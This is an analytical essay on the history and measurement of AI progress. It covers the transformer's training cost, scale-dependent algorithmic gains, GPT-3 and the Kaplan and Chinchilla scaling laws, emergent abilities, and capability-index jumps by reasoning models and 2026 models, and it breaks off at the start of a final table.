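Softmax turns scores into weights, and *d* is the length of each key. Dividing by the square root of *d* keeps the scores from growing too large. In one of the paper's examples, the network connects the verb "making" with the words "more difficult" later in the sentence.

The transformer's comparisons between words don't depend on one another, so the processor can do them all at once, and information passes between any two words in a single step. For ordinary sentences, an attention layer also needs less arithmetic than a recurrent layer. If a sentence has *n* words and the network uses *d* numbers for each, an attention layer takes roughly *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is 1.3 million operations against 13 million. For texts of more than 512 words, the attention layer needs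 more operations, though the transformer can still do them in parallel.

Attention was already a common addition to recurrent networks. The new step was to keep attention and drop recurrence. The researchers then had to add a code for each word's position, since otherwise the network would have treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

### What the transformer cost to invent

The researchers trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics processors. The large version took three and a half days to train and scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4. A smaller version, trained for twelve hours with about a twenty-third of the compute used for the previous best, scored 27.3, which also beat every earlier system.

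*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the training runs described in *Attention Is All You Need* took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. This may be too low. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that each large model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they trained one for German and one for French, which together took 4.6 × 10¹⁹. About twenty smaller variants would bring the total to roughly 10²⁰. The difference hardly matters here, because either total would take that single machine between one and three weeks.

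Experiments left out of the paper would add to the compute total. The paper's note on contributions credits one researcher with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". Barnett therefore treats his figure as a minimum for the compute the team used, but not for what the invention required, since people with less hardware could have used it more carefully.

The transformer's eight inventors were not much like Yudkowsky's team in a basement, because most of them worked at Google and had its colleagues, code and salaries. But a university department could have afforded the hardware they needed, and they released their code along with the paper.

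### How much were better methods worth?

The usual measure of a new method's value is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the new method needs a twentieth of the compute, the gain is 20. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

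The best-known figure for language models is much larger. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, analysed hundreds of models and estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They still considered this less important than the growth in compute over the same period. The figure sounds encouraging for a small team, because it seems to mean that anyone could now get a 2012 result with a tiny fraction of the 2012 hardware, and that another decade of ideas might bring a similar gain.

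Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or different version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

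Most of the components helped very little. A newer activation function (the rule that determines an artificial neuron's output) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44. Switching between common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. The largest gains came from rescaling the numbers inside the network at a different point (1.87) and from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters (1.67).

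The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time, the total came to about 76, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

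### An advantage that grows with scale

The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the gain from the transformer depends on how much compute one uses. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each. Some error will always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimate of that first. The rest falls as a power of compute:

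remaining error = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

The exponent *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer built in the style of 2017. At these values, halving the remaining error takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM, but only about 2,400 times as much for the transformer.

The transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target gets harder. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with compute. The exponents imply that an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^1.33 to match a 2017-style transformer trained with *C*, so the gain grows as *C*^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute.

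By contrast, the small improvements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.093 for the fully modern transformer. These improvements helped by about the same factor at every scale tested.

For 2023 the researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and arrived at a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM. Because the separate gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add up:

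| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two grow with scale. Their product is about 1,300 (352 × 3.7), which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second is the move from the published Kaplan scaling law to the better Chinchilla law, and its value here assumes that developers followed those recipes. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, improvements they did not count, or errors in their exponents could account for the difference.

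A steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore be partly an illusion. If nobody had a new idea after the transformer but developers kept spending more on compute, each year's models would still look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same ability, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. In one calculation, the efficiency of a series of ever larger transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this kind of effect as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

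### What a small team gets from such an idea

Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its value went to people with a lot of hardware. Suppose the small team and the laboratory with ten thousand times its compute have both been training LSTMs and now switch to transformers. If the exponents hold, the laboratory gains about twenty times as much as the team. Its lead, measured by the LSTM compute needed to match each one's results, grows from a factor of 10,000 to about 200,000. If the small team had invented the transformer, its relative position would have worsened unless it could keep the idea secret.

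Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved by a factor of only about 20 over a decade, less than the factor of 32 they allow for better hardware. Gundlach's later *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that progress with size and data held fixed was about 1.6 times a year, compared with nearly three times a year in Ho's work.

But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a very small amount of compute. One of the processors in Google's 2017 machine could do it in under twenty minutes. A team of ten whose processors sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would get through about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. That is a fifth of the amount behind the 2023 figures, and it would give the team most of the gain those figures describe. Its rivals, though, use far more compute, and a gain that depends on scale keeps growing for them.

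Scale also affects who can recognise a good idea. A method that is hundreds of times better than its predecessor at large scale may look only modestly better in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even look worse there. A team without much hardware could therefore discover something important and drop it. This didn't happen with the transformer, which was plainly better than its rivals after twelve hours on eight processors, although that small test couldn't show how much better it would become.

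A team can partly get round this problem by training models of several sizes and seeing whether the lines diverge. This is not expensive. The final experiments that revealed the transformer's steeper slope took three days on eight graphics processors. A small team could test a new idea the same way, and might know it had found an improvement long before it could afford to use it. Predicting the size of the eventual gain is much harder.

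### How far to trust the numbers

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than half as many as AlexNet. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each piece of text, training it took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figures come from extending the curves to more than 60,000 times as much compute, a scale at which nobody has trained an LSTM to check them. The figures of 7.9 and 29 come from experiments, while 77, 352 and 3,360 depend on extrapolation.

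Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain over such a distance. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curve held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The upper figure exceeds Ho's original estimate. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the 88% share is more reliable than the 3,360 total.

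The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well, but because they had stopped using LSTMs, they never made the same effort for them. The team tuned the learning rate for both kinds of network and found that a single-layer LSTM did better than a two-layer one, but it concedes that better settings could narrow the gap with the transformer. Similarly, researchers long thought that an older optimiser was much worse for transformers than the standard one, until a 2025 study found that the right settings removed most of the difference.

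The experiments also didn't test the effect of changing the training data, since they used the same dataset throughout. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better data. Beren says that he bases this on experience and offers no detailed evidence. If he is right, a small team's prospects depend on whether it can get the data, which may have little to do with compute or clever design.

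MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster progress, with the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This does not flatly contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who stopped at 2023 and studied only the main stage of training. The newer estimate includes the later stages and follows the model that used the least compute to reach each level. It is the more relevant estimate for a team that wants to match what the best models could do a year ago, but it is much less useful for judging whether a team could overtake the leaders, who can use the same methods.

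Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large scale but offer a different reason. Researchers may have found methods that suit huge amounts of compute because they expected to have that much. Few had a reason to look for methods that make the most of a small, fixed supply. If compute stopped growing, or if someone set out to improve AI without more of it, researchers might find different ideas, as already happens to some extent in university laboratories.

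The history of both inventions gives this argument some support. AlexNet's designers built it around the graphics cards they had, and the transformer's inventors wanted a network that would keep many processors busy at once. Neither team was trying to find the best use of a fixed amount of arithmetic. This is a reason to think that good small-scale methods could exist, but nobody has shown how good they would be. The LSTM experiments don't show this either, because they measure only the methods that people looked for.

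## GPT-3: capability gained by adding compute

In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, a transformer that continues a text one token (about 0.7 of a word on average) at a time. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, using almost the same method with roughly a hundred times the compute. It could do several things that GPT-2 did badly or not at all.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which was still trained to predict the next token. It kept GPT-2's design, except that some layers compare each token only with its neighbours, which saves arithmetic. But the number of parameters rose from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, and training compute rose from tens of petaflop/s-days to 3,640. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages.

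Training GPT-3 was expensive even for OpenAI. The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug in their filter left some in. They couldn't afford to train the model again, so they estimated how much the remaining questions affected its scores and found that the effect was small for most tests.

GPT-3's size was a small jump by the measure AI Impacts applied to ships and bridges. The largest ordinary language models had already grown from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. At that pace, another tenfold increase would have taken a little under a year.

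The model's abilities were more surprising. Developers normally adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put ten to a hundred examples in the text given to the model, and it would continue the pattern with its parameters unchanged. This is called few-shot learning. GPT-2 had shown traces of the ability but answered only 4% of one set of factual questions. GPT-3 answered 15% of them when given only an instruction and 30% when also given examples.

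GPT-3 also got 80% of three-digit additions right, though nobody had trained it to do arithmetic. A version with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, got fewer than 10% right. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers. It often made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one. GPT-3 could also remove stray punctuation from inside words two times out of three, but it could almost never spell a word backwards. People shown its short news articles could tell them from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

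GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, bear directly on whether the field needed new ideas. Doubling the size of the best models had recently improved the score by only 1.5%, and other researchers had concluded that making models ever larger was the wrong approach. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when the researchers presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises with examples. This format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so a team that had tried it only on small models would probably have abandoned it.

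### The law that justified the expense

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had reported the loss of transformers trained at sizes from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

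The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. If the developer has enough text and chooses the best size of model for the budget, the fitted law is:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

*C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days and *C*₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so the predicted error falls by about 11%. Two such steps cover roughly the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-3:

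| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 36.4 | 2.22 | 11% |
| 364 | 1.98 | 14% |
| 3,640 | 1.76 | 17% |

These are small gains for a great deal of money, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2^20). The law was valuable because the gains were predictable. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the curve continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight bend. Changing the network's proportions hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with the number of parameters held fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent.

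The law can't hold forever, because some of the loss can't be removed. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it must fail by around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Google's 2022 model PaLM used nearly three times that amount and was still gaining abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that more training compute was still improving models.

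### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan's team had also worked out how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers followed this advice, and for two years they mostly built bigger models while training each on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and text:

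*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The other two terms are penalties for having too small a model and too little training text. Compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. They found that it is best to increase *N* and *D* about equally, each by a factor of a little over three for ten times the compute.

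The earlier error came partly from the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, so the results understated what shorter runs could do and distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. Most of their models were also very small, which made extrapolation less reliable because the best size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

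Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. This efficiency gain accounted for 16% of the progress in Gundlach's calculation.

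The correction also changes the worked example. Under Chinchilla's scaling, halving the part of the loss that a developer can remove takes roughly 90 times the compute, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of that part. This is compatible with Kaplan's 11%, which refers to the whole loss, including the part no one can remove.

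Researchers still use scaling laws of the form in both papers, but they no longer expect the numbers to carry over from one set of experiments to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a description of particular experiments, since the slope can change with the setting. Gundlach's small transformers, for example, needed about 2,400 times the compute to halve the removable loss, rather than 90 times. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps the general advice to balance model size against the amount of training text but drops the claim to an exact exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better. The formula also covers only training compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards.

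Developers also no longer scale only training compute. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but GPT-3's users cared about abilities such as addition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

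The table shows the training compute at which some of these abilities appeared. The last column shows how long the team of ten would need for the same amount of training if its processors sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time for the small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 day |
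| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 9 months |
| Benefit from writing out the steps of a maths problem | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 years |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 79 years |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, the task in the last row. OpenAI's researchers suspected its design, or the practice of training it only to predict the next token, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than guessing with the same kind of design as GPT-3. The version that succeeded used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A 62-billion-parameter version, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, did not succeed. In this case, more compute was enough without the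 changes the researchers had suggested.

These thresholds aren't fixed, however. On 14 tasks, the smaller version of PaLM beat chance where the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this, though nobody ran the expensive experiments needed to separate the two. One group found that extra training on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got a similar effect with 11 billion. A large developer may discover that an ability is possible, and others may then find a way to get it with a smaller model.

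### How much of the jump comes from the scoring?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Fogelson and colleagues set out the mathematics and extend it. An answer that counts as correct only if every token is right is like the fifty-step job that a single mistake spoils. If the answer is *T* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

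success rate = *p*^*T*

A steady rise in *p* then produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb:

| Rate for a single token | Success on a 5-token answer | Success on a 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The last column shows almost no improvement until the single-token rate passes 80%, although the model is learning throughout. The scaling laws describe the loss, which can be converted into these rates. If *L* is the removable loss per token, then *p* is about e^(−*L*) and the success rate is about e^(−*LT*). The loss can therefore fall smoothly for years while the success rate stays close to zero.

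Wei and colleagues had already found some evidence for this. On six of their emergent tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual score. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance, so those models were improving in a way the scores didn't show.

But the scoring doesn't seem to explain everything. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from below 10% to 80% with about 14 times the compute. *LT* is the negative logarithm of the success rate, whatever the length of the answer, so it fell at least tenfold, from 2.3 or more to 0.22. At the Chinchilla rate, 14 times the compute would reduce the removable loss on ordinary text by only about a third. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated the jump, but the model's arithmetic also improved much faster than its general ability to predict text.

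Wei and colleagues also found jumps on several multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and Word in Context, where the model only has to pick one option rather than get a long string of tokens right. They concluded that harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps. A defender of the smooth view can reply that scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Such a curve is smooth, but its lower end looks flat when seen alone.

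The dispute is still open, and part of it is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong score but rises smoothly on a finer one. A finer measure helps with forecasting only if someone chooses it in advance. A laboratory that had tracked the single-token rate on addition could have seen the improvement coming, but it would first have had to think of testing addition. Bengio and colleagues still describe AI abilities as "jagged", with leading systems succeeding at some hard tasks and failing at easier ones, and they think progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or accelerate. Although the loss falls smoothly, it is still hard to predict which abilities will come next.

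### Who gets the surprise

Forecasters have underestimated progress even on MMLU, a well-known test. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for later years, averaging 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher had passed the first figure by the end of 2021, and Chinchilla passed the second in March 2022, fifteen months early. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, so that part of the surprise came from a better method, but the method concerned how to use a very large amount of compute.

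A small team could in principle be surprised in the same way. Eight-digit addition appeared in a model with 40 million parameters, smaller than AlexNet. But most of the abilities in the survey appeared above 10²² FLOP, and the most demanding ones were decades out of reach for ten people with a few processors. The models that matched or passed GPT-3 in size by early 2022, such as Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, came from organisations with a lot of hardware. The scaling law took less compute to find, since it came from models no bigger than GPT-2, but acting on it required a large cluster.

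Whether such a developer keeps its lead depends partly on what people want from the model. Suppose one developer has 90 times the effective compute of another, and so half the error rate. On a test where the smaller developer's model scores 98%, the larger one's scores 99%, and few users would notice the difference. But if a job requires a hundred such answers in a row to be correct, the success rates are 13% and 37%. Fogelson and colleagues show more generally that when a score has a maximum, developers whose compute grows at different rates end up with similar scores, because they all approach that maximum. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, the gap can last or widen.

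GPT-3 only partly supports the scale view's claim that outsiders can see a large advance coming. An outsider who knew about OpenAI's cluster could have predicted a large model and, with Kaplan's formula, roughly its loss, but not that it would be able to add three-digit numbers. Still, that unexpected ability required a very large training run, which only a few organisations could pay for.

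## Reasoning models and Claude Mythos: jumps measured since 2024

OpenAI used GPT-3's extra compute for training. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a model that also uses a lot of compute while it answers, and scores on difficult tests began to rise faster. Some later models seemed to come much earlier than expected, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Measuring these jumps requires a scale that covers models released years apart, because no single test stays useful that long.

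### One scale for many tests

GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both have scored zero on a test that challenges today's best models, while every recent model gets nearly full marks on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) showed how to combine many such tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch AI uses a revised version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

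The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. It needs only about 13 points to do the same on the puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

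ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum, according to its *FAQ*. A score of 174 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Comparing the points with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives them some meaning. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The relationship that Ho and colleagues fitted implies that the time horizon doubles with every gain of about four and a half ECI points.

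A single score is quite uncertain. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at the recent pace. The previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, was only 0.8 points lower, so the order of the two could easily be wrong. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number really captures a model's abilities. Anthropic's models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

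### What o1 changed

Reasoning models, such as o1, write out long working before they answer. Some earlier models also did better on maths problems when they wrote out the steps, but developers trained reasoning models to do this well, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can tell whether an answer is right. Letting the trained model write for longer can improve its answers further, but takes more compute each time someone uses it.

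The full version of o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 142.7. Epoch AI has fitted a trend line to the best models without this kind of reasoning. On that date the line was at about 134.3 and rising by a little over 6 points a year, so o1 was about sixteen months ahead of that trend.

Other developers soon had their own reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 both date from January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Anthropic followed in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8, within a point of o1. By the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed o1, scoring 144.6.

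OpenAI's lead lasted about half a year, although it was a large company with plenty of hardware. A small team with the same idea would probably have found it harder to stay ahead, at least after releasing a product. Anyone who used o1-preview could see that the approach worked, the kind of knowledge Wiener considered the one real secret of the atomic bomb. A team that kept its system private might have kept its lead longer, but would also have needed the compute to train and run it.

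### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

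A flexible curve can fit almost any set of known points, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later points that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors, mainly over the following six months. Then they added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve predicted best.

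On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the results best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't establish exactly how fast progress is now. Epoch's later fit, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The gap between the two lines in September 2024 is just under five points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

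WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the result may mean little. But the three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may have sped up less in work that a computer can't easily grade.

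The date of the change is also less certain than the two-line fit suggests. In an earlier analysis with data back to 2021, Epoch AI found that the pace rose in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in the time horizon sped up less, by 40%, and Epoch AI dated that change to October. Developers were changing several things in those months, and the data can't separate their effects.

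### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their programs.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about fifteen benchmarks into one scale, and most of them test whether a model can build a working attack on a known flaw. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released sixteen days later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

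The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

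Anthropic also has its own version of the ECI for measuring general ability. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It overlaps too little with the public data for the scores to be comparable. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview was about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. That gain would have taken about six months at Anthropic's previous pace.

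Anthropic estimated the acceleration by fitting one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The answer depended heavily on where the first line stopped:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

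The later breakpoint leaves only two months for the second line, so its slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, that slope would have been about a third lower. The model's distance above the old line is a steadier measure of the jump. Anthropic put this at 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the 13.6 points a year it used for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.7, from a cheaper series of models, came out nine days later and was only one point above the old line.

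Much of the jump disappears when Mythos Preview is compared with the whole field. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd cites an outside estimate that the model would have scored about 161 on Epoch's public scale, and he had heard that even this was slightly too high. Epoch's trend line stood at 159.5 that week. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks, but a reader pointed out that the estimate had been made by converting Anthropic's own figures to the public scale. The jump therefore looks smaller mainly because the model is being compared with the whole field instead of with Anthropic's earlier models. Opus 4.6 was about two points below the public trend in February, so part of what looked like a leap from inside the company was catching up. Claude Fable 5, a general-release model from the next generation of the same family,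 was within a point of the public trend in June.

### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model's first ECI score as 166, less than a month ahead of the trend. By November its score was 169, which would put it three months ahead. Epoch had changed its statistical method between the two scores, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

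The model's gains were uneven. It scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no jump on a rival index of general ability, where the model only equalled OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic's spring advance in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had been so far ahead five months earlier.

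The next record was a larger jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. Epoch's earlier trend for reasoning models gives about 168 for that date and does not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, so the model was about five months early. Its score was at the top of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of new record-holders to fall. Bogaart and her colleagues call the jump notable but warn that it is "just one data point."

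OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Eight days is too short to copy a model, so OpenAI must already have been making similar progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as the leaders on the ECI as well. Epoch gave them and four other models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

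### Months ahead, against a yardstick of decades

None of the recent jumps comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity:

| Model | Date | Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
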